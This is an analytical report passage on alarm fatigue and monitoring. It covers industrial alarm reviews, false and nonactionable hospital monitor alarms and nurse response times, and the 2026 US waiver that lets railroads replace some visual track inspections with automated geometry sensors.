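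One proposal is to review every critical alarm against EEMUA 191. An analyst judges 35 statements about whether the operator can notice the alarm, keep track of it among others, diagnose the cause, plan a response and carry it out. Each alarm takes around 15 minutes, so reviewing the roughly 1,775 high-priority alarms at Milford Haven would have taken about 444 hours. The process therefore begins by checking which alarms really are critical. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) reports that operators who know what to do seldom take the wrong action, which supports the focus on noticing and diagnosis.

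The review is a good way to find badly designed alarms, but it does not measure how operators respond either. Hunter and his co-authors, who work for the consultancy that developed it, had completed only preliminary tests with three British sites and did not report whether operators responded better afterwards. Alarm counts are also still necessary, because better wording or colour will not help an operator who receives 281 alarms in ten minutes.

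Simulator drills come closer to answering the objection. A company can trigger a critical alarm during a simulated alarm flood and record whether the crew takes the right action in time. If crews succeed in all of 30 such drills, the company can be about 95 percent confident that they would fail less than one time in ten under similar conditions, because crews with a 10 percent failure rate would pass all 30 only about 4 percent of the time. Drills with few other alarms would not justify the same confidence, since operators at Milford Haven had to notice the drum alarm among hundreds of others.

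## Heart monitors and false alarms in hospitals

Nurses in intensive care hear frequent alarms on ordinary days, whereas the alarm flood at Milford Haven came on one exceptional morning. A bedside monitor usually tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and any of these can set off an alarm. The nurse then has to decide whether to go to the patient, often after many earlier alarms that required no action.

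### One month in San Francisco

The most detailed count of hospital monitor alarms is now more than ten years old. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units treated 461 patients, whose monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

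Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 audible heart rhythm alarms of six types were true or false. They compared each alarm with the full set of heart signals, the blood pressure and oxygen readings, and the patient's medical record, and found that 88.8 percent were false. When two of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent.

| What the monitor reported | Alarms | False |
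|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| Chaotic quivering that pumps no blood (ventricular fibrillation) | 158 | 32% |
| Fast beats from the lower chambers (ventricular tachycardia) | 3,861 | 87% |
| The same at 50–100 beats a minute (accelerated ventricular rhythm) | 4,361 | 95% |
| A three-second pause | 2,239 | 88% |
| Very slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

These six types made up only about 3 percent of the audible alarms, and a single patient produced 45 percent of the sample. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms would still be false, so the high false-alarm rate does not depend on one patient. Drew and colleagues examined only alarms that went off, so their figures do not measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

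Many false alarms came from how the software processed good signals. Five electrodes give seven "leads", each showing the heart's voltage from a different angle. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak signals in the leads from the limb electrodes, so the software missed some heartbeats, although the chest lead showed them clearly. In 91 percent of the false alarms for no heartbeat, at least one lead showed a heartbeat.

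Movement caused other errors. When a patient brushes their teeth, six of the seven leads can look like ventricular tachycardia while the seventh shows a normal rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, and often neither was the clean one. A nurse who checked the alarm on the screen would then see the same corrupted signal that had triggered it. Looking at the patient is an independent check, because the nurse can see that they are brushing their teeth and are not in cardiac arrest.

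Monitor settings also contributed to the alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the hospital's standard upper alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit or silenced the repeated rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Staff had switched on the pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

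More recent counts are also high. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports about 123 alarms per bed per day in ordinary surgical and medical units, and 142 and 157 in two temporary COVID-19 units. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 85 percent were technical alarms, caused by a loose electrode or another sensor fault. Because researchers count different alarms in different kinds of unit, these figures cannot show whether hospital alarms have become less frequent since 2013.

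Technical alarms alert staff when the monitor stops working properly, which is the kind of warning FirstEnergy's operators needed in 2003. The UCSF monitors sounded a continuous foghorn tone when noise in the signal forced them to suspend rhythm detection. But when most alarms are technical, staff can easily overlook the few that signal a real loss of protection.

### True alarms that need no action

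Many accurate alarms also need no treatment, and better sensors will not remove them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues distinguished these from false alarms in a 2015 video study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

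On an ordinary ward, 39 percent of the alarms about the children's condition were valid, but only 1 percent were actionable. In intensive care, 76 percent were valid and 13 percent actionable. If better equipment had removed every invalid alarm, about 97 percent of the remaining ward alarms and about 83 percent of those in intensive care would still have needed no action. Heart rate alarms in intensive care were the clearest case, as 95 percent were accurate but only 1 percent needed action.

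The San Francisco data also show that few true alarms in adults called for treatment. Of 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment in hospital, even when the alarm is correct.

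*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a week-long count by Lawless of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Lawless classed 68 percent as false and 26 percent as set off by staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 5 percent led to a change in treatment.

Researchers also use "nonactionable" in two ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Bonafide and colleagues count false alarms as nonactionable, while *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses the term only for accurate alarms that need no intervention.

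### Do frequent alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in, or to look through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They compared that time with the number of nonactionable alarms the same child had produced in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
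|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The groups with the most alarms had only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

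The researchers could not adjust for workload, which is a serious gap because a nurse may respond slowly when she is busy with a very sick child or another patient in trouble. Four of the 36 nurses also said they had responded faster because they knew about the cameras. If a child's last 80 alarms needed no action, the next one probably won't either, so a slower response may reflect sound judgement about that child as much as fatigue.

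A larger study at the same hospital supports the idea that nurses judge alarms well. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when it was actionable. They responded faster when they had only one patient, when no family member was at the bedside, and when they had already answered an alarm from the same child. They became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, which fits the view that staff learn over time to discount alarms.

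The one-minute figure probably overstates the nurses' skill. If the researchers used the 2015 definition, an alarm counted as actionable mainly because someone acted on it. If a child's oxygen dropped and recovered before the nurse arrived, the alarm might be recorded as nonactionable, and the slow response would be left out of the average. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a test of a smartwatch designed to help nurses sort alarms. Nurses without the watch took a median of 8.1 minutes to answer actionable alarms and 3.6 minutes to answer the others. With the watch, they took 3.3 and 1.6 minutes.

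Frequent alarms did little to slow the response to severe alarms in the Swedish emergency departments. Staff had to confirm these alarms at the bedside, and their median response time was 11 seconds. It rose by only one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour. The departments logged about 100 technical alarms in the quietest hour of the day and up to 350 in the busiest. A difference of 250 alarms would therefore delay the response to severe alarms by about two seconds and to milder ones by nearly a minute. Staff clearly treated the two levels differently, although pressing a button to confirm an alarm does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

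The evidence on deaths is weaker. In 2010 a monitored patient died at an American medical centre after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued an alert that counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals reported these events voluntarily, so the true number is unknown. The reports also don't show how often staff heard an alarm and rescued the patient, or whether fewer alarms would have prevented the deaths. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "complacency" also applies to alarm fatigue, because investigators tend to infer the fatigue from the missed alarm it is meant to explain.

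### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the default limits for all patients. After the 2013 count, UCSF turned its accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms into silent messages. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1 percent of the audible total. Whalen's team at another hospital instead gave the same alarm the highest priority, so that nurses would check it when it occurred. Drew and colleagues objected that a loud alarm makes no sense for a rhythm that patients tolerate and nobody treats, and the guideline supports them.

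A 2016 pilot study, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and standard staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. A default limit that suits most patients is still wrong for a patient whose normal heart rate is 135. Nurses can set limits for each patient, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018) that competing demands and alarm fatigue may keep them from doing so. Drew and colleagues wanted the monitor to detect repeated alarms and suggest a new limit, then suggest restoring the old one when the patient improved. The second prompt is as important as the first because a limit that stays high after the patient recovers would hide a new problem.

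A delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms that end by themselves in that time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Welch calculated from stored data that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70 percent, but did not examine what happened to patients.

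The harm from delaying an alarm depends on the condition. One UCSF unit used an alarm for changes in the heart signal that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Doctors diagnose this only when the change lasts at least a minute, and 91 percent of the alarms were shorter, so a one-minute delay would do little harm. With ventricular tachycardia, the same delay could be fatal. A ten-second delay would have removed 85 percent of the 168 true alarms and kept all 12 life-threatening episodes. A 30-second delay would also have kept all 12, but staff would have learned of each cardiac arrest half a minute late.

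Many hospitals have tried changing the electrodes every day because dried-out or loose ones are thought to cause false alarms. At UCSF, poor signals accounted for only 9 percent of the false rhythm alarms. If perfect electrode care had prevented all of those, the share of rhythm alarms that were false would have dropped from 88.8 to about 88 percent. Electrode care should help more with technical alarms, which were the most common kind in Sweden. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier projects that reduced heart alarms by 9 to 50 percent by adjusting alarm limits and preparing the skin properly, but because the projects combined these changes, they do not show how much the skin preparation contributed.

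Monitoring fewer patients reduces both false alarms and alarms that need no action. Swedish staff said that inexperienced teams connected patients to monitors without considering why, and a junior doctor described removing a monitor as the more active decision. Cleveland Clinic, an Ohio-based hospital group, required doctors to choose a reason for monitoring from a standard list, according to its *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*. The number of low-risk patients on heart monitors outside intensive care dropped by 15.5 percent. Over 13 months there were 122 cardiac arrests, compared with 126 in the 13 months before.

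Those counts are too small to prove that the change was safe. Chance could explain the difference, and the figures are compatible with anything from about 28 percent fewer arrests to 21 percent more. Patients outside the guidelines are also not necessarily low-risk. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Telemetry Monitoring for Non Cardiac Conditions in the Acute Care Setting* describes six months of monitoring orders in which 13.8 percent of admissions fell outside the American Heart Association's list, most often because of conditions such as respiratory failure and sepsis, which the list does not address.

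Software can also check an alarm against a second signal before sounding it. In 2008 Aboukhalil and colleagues tested a program that compared heart rhythm alarms with blood pressure, which should collapse if the heart has stopped pumping. It silenced about 60 percent of the false alarms and no true ones, except for ventricular tachycardia, where it silenced 9.4 percent of true alarms. If it had silenced the same share of UCSF's 12 life-threatening episodes, staff would have lost about one warning a month. The actual loss might be smaller, because a long episode lowers blood pressure more than a short one.

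The program also needs a pressure sensor inside an artery, and only 28 percent of the alarms judged at UCSF included that signal. Reading all seven leads would need no extra equipment and would directly address the false reports of missing heartbeats, but a hospital would still have to measure how many true alarms the new software suppressed.

### What the rules require

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*, hospitals first had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, and from January 2016 they also needed policies for managing alarms. In January 2026 the requirement moved to a new chapter as NPG.01.05.01, and OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reported that the chapter introduced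 no new requirements.

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms using staff input, the risk to patients, their own incidents and published guidance. They must also consider whether each signal adds needlessly to alarm fatigue. Hospitals must then write policies on suitable settings, who may change limits or turn alarms off, and how staff respond. The policies must also cover checks that each alarm is set accurately, works properly and is detectable.

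These rules directly address overrides, but a hospital can comply without reducing its alarms or measuring how quickly staff respond. Staff also may not use the authority that a clear policy gives them. In Philadelphia, a nurse needed a doctor's order to change an alarm limit. Swedish nurses could change limits on their own judgement before the doctor arrived, but staff said that people rarely adapted the limits to the patient.

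The main standard for manufacturers is IEC 60601-1-8, which covers alarms on medical equipment. It ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a burst of ten sound pulses. A medium-priority alarm has a flashing yellow light and three pulses, and a low-priority alarm has a steady yellow or cyan light and one or two pulses, if it sounds at all. Equipment must show when an alarm has been silenced. A 2020 amendment added more recognizable sounds, such as a heartbeat for heart alarms, because people struggled to learn the earlier melodies. The standard helps nurses tell urgent alarms from minor ones, but it doesn't limit how many alarms may sound.

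### Moving the watching off the ward

In 2014 Cleveland Clinic handed part of the monitoring to technicians in a separate building. The technicians watched heart rhythms and other vital signs around the clock for patients outside intensive care at four hospitals. They dismissed unimportant alarms, called the ward nurse about others, and could alert an emergency team directly if a patient seemed close to cardiac arrest. In 2016 Cantillon and colleagues published the results of the first 13 months.

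The monitoring unit watched 99,048 patients (monitoring orders, according to The Hospitalist) and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 a day for each nursing unit. Nurses on a unit that gets 17 calls a day are in a much better position than a nurse who hears an alarm every eight minutes, although the San Francisco patients were far sicker.

The hospitals called emergency teams to 3,243 patients. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the hour before. The technicians correctly notified staff in 772 of those cases (79 percent) and missed or misreported the other 207. The remaining 2,264 cases had no such change for the technicians to notice. Overall, the technicians gave a correct warning in about 24 percent of the emergencies.

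Comparing the technicians' notifications with emergency calls is a good check because staff recorded the calls for other reasons. Reviewing only the notifications would not have revealed the 207 misses. But Cleveland Clinic gave no equivalent figure for the nurses who watched the monitors before, so the 79 percent does not show that the technicians did better.

The technicians warned an emergency team directly about 105 patients, of whom 27 went into cardiac arrest. That is about one in four, which is high enough for a team to take each urgent warning seriously. Staff resuscitated 25 of the 27, and Cantillon compared this 93 percent with a national survival rate of about 24 percent. The comparison is misleading because many patients whose hearts restart die later in hospital, and because these 27 had an emergency team on its way before the arrest.

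Cleveland Clinic chose this design mainly because technicians away from the ward have fewer distractions. However, they also have less information about the patient. Swedish staff said that they interpret alarms using the patient's condition, history and appearance, and warned against "getting stuck in numbers". A technician who sees the toothbrushing pattern has to call someone to look at the patient. The arrangement therefore relies on a nurse being free to go, so technicians can reduce nurses' work but not replace them.

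Nurses do not necessarily oppose the handover. Most of the 24 nurses surveyed in the 2016 pilot favoured central staff to manage alarms, and most favoured smarter alarms. The profession's larger concern is the number of nurses left at the bedside. The American Nurses Association (2025) welcomed a new Joint Commission goal on nurse staffing, which requires hospitals to follow staffing policies, and described it as the result of years of campaigning. The goal took effect in January 2026.

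Reducing the number of technicians raises a similar concern. Cleveland Clinic reported that correct notifications later rose to 84 percent, and said it was testing equipment that would let fewer technicians watch more patients. The Hospitalist later reported that the number of patients per technician had doubled and that clinical outcomes had improved. The 84 percent figure dates from when the equipment was still in feasibility studies, so it cannot show how well technicians detect emergencies when each watches twice as many patients.

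The same check would work for cameras or AI systems that watch patients in place of bedside staff. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI have released guidance on responsible AI use in healthcare, but a hospital still needs its own measurements. It could compare the system's warnings with every fall, arrest and emergency call, including those the system missed, and collect the same figures for bedside staff before the change. If it introduced the system on some wards before others, in random order, it could also separate the system's effect from other changes in care.

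## Automated track inspection on American railroads

In 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railroad safety regulator, granted several freight railroads a waiver from its inspection rule. The waiver lets them inspect some main lines by eye once a week instead of twice, provided that sensors on trains also measure the track. It sets numerical limits on track defects, unlike hospital alarm rules, which set no limits on false alarms or response times. A railroad that exceeds the defect limits must restore the second weekly inspection.

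### What inspectors and sensors look for

Federal rules sort track into classes by how fast trains may travel on it. They normally require two visual inspections a week on Class 4 track, where freight trains may run at up to 60 mph, and on slower main lines that carry passengers or heavy traffic. The inspector usually drives along the rails in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with an extra set of rail wheels, and gets out to examine anything suspicious. Typical faults are worn rail, loose joints and fasteners, rotten ties, raised spikes, poor drainage, and gaps in the ballast, the crushed stone that supports the track.

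A track geometry measurement system records the shape of the track instead. Lasers and other sensors on a railcar, truck or locomotive take five main measurements:

- Gauge is the distance between the two rails.
- Alignment is how far a rail strays to the left or right of its proper line.
- Profile is how far a rail rises or dips along its length.
- Cross-level is the difference in height between the two rails.
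- Warp is the change in cross-level between two nearby points, which shows how much the track twists.

Each class has its own limits. Engineers measure profile as the distance between the rail and the midpoint of an imaginary 62-foot string stretched along it. The limit on Class 4 track is 2 inches. If the rail dips by 2.1 inches, the railroad must repair it or treat the track as Class 3, which limits freight trains to 40 mph. A dip of 2.5 inches breaks the Class 3 limit too, so trains must slow to 25 mph. FRA calls a fault that lowers the track by two or more classes a "multiclass drop" defect, referred to below as a severe defect.

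The sensors would record a half-inch twist that an inspector in a moving truck could easily overlook, but they do not detect a missing bolt or a washout until the track has shifted.

### A test that scored both methods

The fairest comparison comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017). Researchers used 11 miles of track in Virginia and 13 in Texas. At each site, four FRA inspectors took turns riding in a hi-rail vehicle and pressed a button whenever they saw a fault. A truck with sensors made four runs, and a technician reviewed the data from each run to remove false alarms. An independent consultant checked the track before and after the inspections and decided which places needed maintenance and which were critical to safety.

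The researchers published each person's results, which give these averages:

| Faults on the consultant's list | Found by inspectors | Found by automated system |
|---|---|---|
| All faults needing maintenance | 39% | 14% |
| Safety-critical faults | 44% | 36% |
| Maintenance faults involving track geometry | 46% | 36% |
| Safety-critical faults involving track geometry | 44% | 50% |

The researchers found no overall difference between inspectors and the automated system in telling faulty track from sound track. Inspectors were better at finding the full range of maintenance problems, and the automated system was better at finding dangerous geometry. Both missed at least half of the faults in every category. The best inspector found 63 percent of the maintenance faults, and the worst found 20 percent.

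The automated system wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the sound stretches of track, compared with 8 percent for the inspectors. The inspectors' figure is misleadingly high because, in scoring the safety-critical categories, the researchers counted reports of real but less urgent faults as false alarms. For all maintenance faults together, inspectors wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of sound stretches.

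The technicians who reviewed the data did not improve detection, because they could only discard what the system had flagged. The researchers suspected that the technicians had learned to avoid false alarms, perhaps because employers penalize false alarms, and refused to call the misses human error. The test also had limits. Inspectors had to stay in the vehicle, although they would normally get out to check a suspicious spot. The sensors rode on a light truck, which does not press the track down as a full railcar does. With only eight results for each method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but neither method did well enough to serve as the standard for judging the other.

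### Joplin, Montana, 2021

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train with 165 people aboard derailed near Joplin, Montana, at 77 mph, within the speed limit. Three passengers died and 49 people were injured. BNSF, one of the largest American freight railroads, owned the track. The NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023) attributes the derailment to a combination of worn rail, a joint that sank under passing trains, unstable ground and misaligned track. Investigators could not confirm that any of the three track faults alone had broken the rules.

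Two days before the derailment, a BNSF inspector drove over the curve and recorded no defects. He had noticed a rougher ride since July, when the railroad installed a bolted section of rail. He pointed out the joints to a supervisor during that last inspection, but they did not stop to look. He had not walked the curve since autumn 2020. He had worked about 224 hours over 17 days that September, including more than 57 in the four days before the derailment. Other inspector jobs were vacant because nobody had applied for them.

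The inspector denied that long hours had affected his work, but the NTSB concluded that his workload had probably prevented him from walking the curve in time. This explanation is more useful than complacency because he had noticed the symptom but lacked the time to find the cause. Requiring two inspections a week does little good if the inspector only drives quickly past a fault he already suspects.

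Geometry cars did no better, finding no defect that required action when they measured the curve on five dates between 17 July and 1 September. FRA's own unstaffed car ran on two of those dates. The cars may have measured correctly, because BNSF resurfaced the curve on 2 September and no geometry car returned before the derailment. Video from three earlier trains on the day of the derailment showed the misalignment growing with each train.

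The NTSB thought a different kind of automated monitor could have caught it. Some locomotives carry sensors that measure how the train jolts and sways and can alert the railroad immediately. If one of these locomotives had passed that day, BNSF might have had time to slow or stop trains. The NTSB recommended fitting main-line trains with monitoring systems, and asked FRA to require that certain alerts automatically trigger a speed restriction until somebody inspects the track. It also insisted that geometry cars should supplement inspectors, not replace them.

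FRA has been slow to act on such advice. The Howard Center, a journalism centre at the University of Maryland, found that FRA had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received from the NTSB between 2015 and 2024 (The Independent, *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*). Three from Joplin were still open.

### From trials to a national waiver

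In 2018 FRA approved test programs in which the largest freight railroads tried different combinations of automated and visual inspection. Several of them never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum. In January 2021 FRA gave BNSF a waiver to expand its program to more routes.

The agency then became more cautious, refusing Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022 and ending the remaining test programs. The track workers' union, the BMWED (2022), welcomed its insistence on frequent visual inspections. BNSF challenged a refusal, and a federal appeals court found FRA's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology. Meanwhile, an advisory group that included railroad and union representatives met 11 times to discuss the trials, but gave up in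 2024 without agreeing.

On 24 April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked for a waiver covering all its members. Unions objected that the railroads did not need one to use more sensors, and the rules did already allow unlimited automated inspection. Jared Cassity of the union SMART-TD said the real aim was to reduce visual inspections and labour (Lassen, 2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*). FRA had to decide whether more automated inspection justified less human inspection.

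Its announcement on 5 December put this gently. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), officials presented the technology as a complement to visual inspections and described the changes to other inspection work as minor. Yet the waiver halves the required number of visits. The decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) is much more informative, and rejected several of the industry's requests:

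| | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated inspections | One a month | At least one a month |
| Action on a severe defect | Within 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Action on other defects | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months above the limits | From the next inspection week |

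The waiver lasts five years and is open to any railroad that meets its conditions. FRA will consider further cuts in visual inspection after the first year. Railroads in the trials most commonly inspected track visually once a week. Under older waivers, the earliest from 1974, some commuter railroads had combined weekly visual inspections with quarterly runs by staffed geometry cars.

For a rough estimate of the harm the change could do, suppose a dangerous fault appears two weeks before it would derail a train, and each inspection finds it at the rate measured in the 2017 test, which was 44 percent for an inspector and 50 percent for sensors if the fault involves track geometry.

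| Inspections | Geometry fault missed for two weeks | Other fault missed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two visual a week | 10% | 10% |
| One visual a week, one automated a month | 24% | 31% |
| One visual a week, one automated a week | 8% | 31% |

Weekly automated runs would make up for the lost visits in detecting geometry faults, but monthly runs would not. Sensors would not help with other kinds of fault, however often they ran. Losing a visit probably reduces protection by less than the table suggests, because an inspector who misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. Many railroads also ran geometry cars before the waiver, so the top row understates their earlier protection.

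Railroads may well exceed the monthly minimum. Railway Supply's *BNSF ODIN track inspection system moves onto locomotives* reports that BNSF expects sensors on ordinary locomotives to raise its automated inspections from 400,000 miles a year to about 5 million. If BNSF spread these evenly over the 24,000 miles of track it plans to include in the waiver, each mile would be inspected about four times a week. Some of the inspections will be on other lines, but the average should still be well above one a month.

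### Who can overrule the sensors

A trained employee must review all the data. Everything the system flags counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it to be an error, such as a false gauge reading where one rail crosses another at a switch. Staff must then measure every confirmed defect on site. This field check is independent of the sensors, but a real defect doesn't get one if the reviewer, who depends on the same data as the system, wrongly dismisses it.

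The deadline for acting on a defect starts only when the reviewer confirms it. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no maximum time. When a defect is severe enough to require immediate action, most of the delay could come before the reviewer confirms it. The automatic speed restriction that the NTSB proposed after Joplin would protect trains in the meantime, but it would also slow some trains for false alarms.

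Railroads must also record whether the system was working properly during each run and report any stretch it missed. This guards against silent failures like the one that disabled the alarms in Ohio in 2003. But a system can run normally and still measure inaccurately. FRA has paid for a 500-foot test track in Colorado where engineers can create dips and misalignments of known size. Regular runs over such a track would show whether a system still detects faults, but the waiver does not require these runs.

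### How the return to full inspection works

After each automated inspection, the railroad calculates how many defects the system found per 100 miles tested, separately for groups of lines that it chooses itself. If the rate is above 2.0 for all defects or 0.1 for severe ones, the railroad must restore twice-weekly visual inspections from the following Sunday until the rate falls.

The effect of the limits depends heavily on the size of the groups. A limit of 0.1 per 100 miles allows one severe defect in every 1,000 miles. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, so an average group has 220 miles and would exceed the limit with a single severe defect on one monthly run. BNSF divided its 24,000 miles into two territories. If they are about equal in size, each could have 12 severe defects and 240 defects in all in a month without exceeding the limits, even if most of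 them were on the same line. Large groups give a steadier estimate of the average but can hide a dangerous stretch. A separate limit for each line would solve this problem.

The more serious weakness is that whether staff must check the system's work depends on the defect rate the system itself reports. Suppose a line has 3.5 defects per 100 miles and the sensors detect half of them. The reported rate is 1.75, and the railroad keeps its reduced inspections. A worse sensor would report an even lower rate. An engineer writing in Railway Age's *Timeout for Tech* makes the general point that missed defects cause failures, so knowing what a system finds is not enough.

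One way the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can discover the problem is to run its own geometry cars over the same lines and compare the results. It asked for money to extend the cars' coverage in *FRA FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). The comparison is a good check for a faulty or badly adjusted sensor, but the waiver allows it without requiring it or setting a schedule. A second geometry car also cannot reveal faults that geometry cars do not measure. At Joplin, FRA's car and BNSF's records both showed no defects in the curve.

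Derailments provide a check that does not depend on the sensors. Railroads must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however little damage it causes, and must give the cause of any that is due to track. But derailments are rare on any one line, and they reveal a bad sensor only after the harm is done. The railroad also usually determines the cause. FRA investigates only accidents that meet strict criteria, such as a death or serious injury, according to WPSU's *See video* (2026).

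The monthly defect reports may be the most useful check. They must list each defect, its location, and whether staff or sensors found it. FRA could count how often an inspector found a geometry defect shortly after the sensors had passed over it. Some of these defects would be new, but a high count would be evidence of poor sensors. The waiver does not require anyone to do this calculation.

Lowering a line's speed limit loosens its geometry limits, so a railroad could lower the speed limit before a measuring run and restore it afterwards without repairing anything. FRA foresaw this manipulation, and the waiver forbids it. The waiver does not, however, require railroads to keep enough inspectors to double their visits at short notice, and the vacancies at Joplin show why doubling visits could be difficult.

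### What the industry's and the union's figures measure

Ted Greener of the AAR claims that automated inspection has in some cases reduced track geometry defects by 90 percent, according to *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, an opinion article by an outside contributor to FreightWaves. He did not name the cases, but the figure probably comes from the test programs, since railroads told FRA that geometry defects had fallen during them. Such a fall is plausible, because when sensors find a dip and the railroad repairs it, the next run finds one fewer defect. This is a benefit, but it covers only the defects that sensors measure and does not show that fewer visual inspections are safe. After analysing the test data, FRA concluded only that the automated systems had shown "potential safety benefits". The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure also claims that some pilot programs,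 which it does not name, found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspections.

The BMWED claims that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that the other 74 percent need a human inspector. It gives no source for these figures. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the 74 percent as a share of the defects that human inspectors found, which is a different claim because it excludes defects that only the sensors found.

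The union also counted the defects in the records that BNSF and Union Pacific submitted before starting under the waiver:

| | All defects found by staff | Geometry defects found by staff | Defects found by sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

About 98 percent of the defects staff found were unrelated to geometry, so the union's figure of 74 percent, if anything, understates that share of inspectors' work. But sensors found more than four times as many geometry defects as staff did at BNSF, and about twice as many at Union Pacific. BNSF's staff found at least 42 severe geometry defects while its sensors found 10, which complicates the industry's case. Some of the severe defects that staff found may have developed between automated runs, or on track the sensors had not yet covered. The union complains that the submissions omit the underlying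 measurements, so outsiders cannot check whether this is so.

Union Pacific's sensors found 14 severe defects. To stay within the waiver's limit overall, the railroad would have had to test at least 14,000 miles, more than six times the track it listed. The limit did not yet apply, but if the union's count is right, some of the railroad's groups could soon have to return to full visual inspection.

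Counting defects also gives a loose fastener the same weight as a severe dip. In the 2017 test, geometry was a factor in about 40 percent of the faults that needed maintenance, but in about three-quarters of the safety-critical ones. These figures come from only 24 miles of track and would differ elsewhere. They suggest that sensors cover more than 26 percent of the danger but leave a substantial part, perhaps a quarter, to inspectors alone.

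### The 2026 rollout and the Altoona derailments

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed in its southern territory on 5 April and planned to start in the north on 5 July. The BMWED says it has confirmed that both railroads cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver was in effect. CSX planned to start on 1 July with more than 4,500 miles of track, using nine unstaffed boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and a locomotive-mounted system. Norfolk Southern began in August.

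Because BNSF staggered the start, inspectors visited the southern lines half as often for three months while the northern lines kept the old schedule. Analysts could compare how defects and derailments changed in each territory from the same months of 2025. Weather and traffic differ between the two, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would be better than a before-and-after comparison of one railroad.

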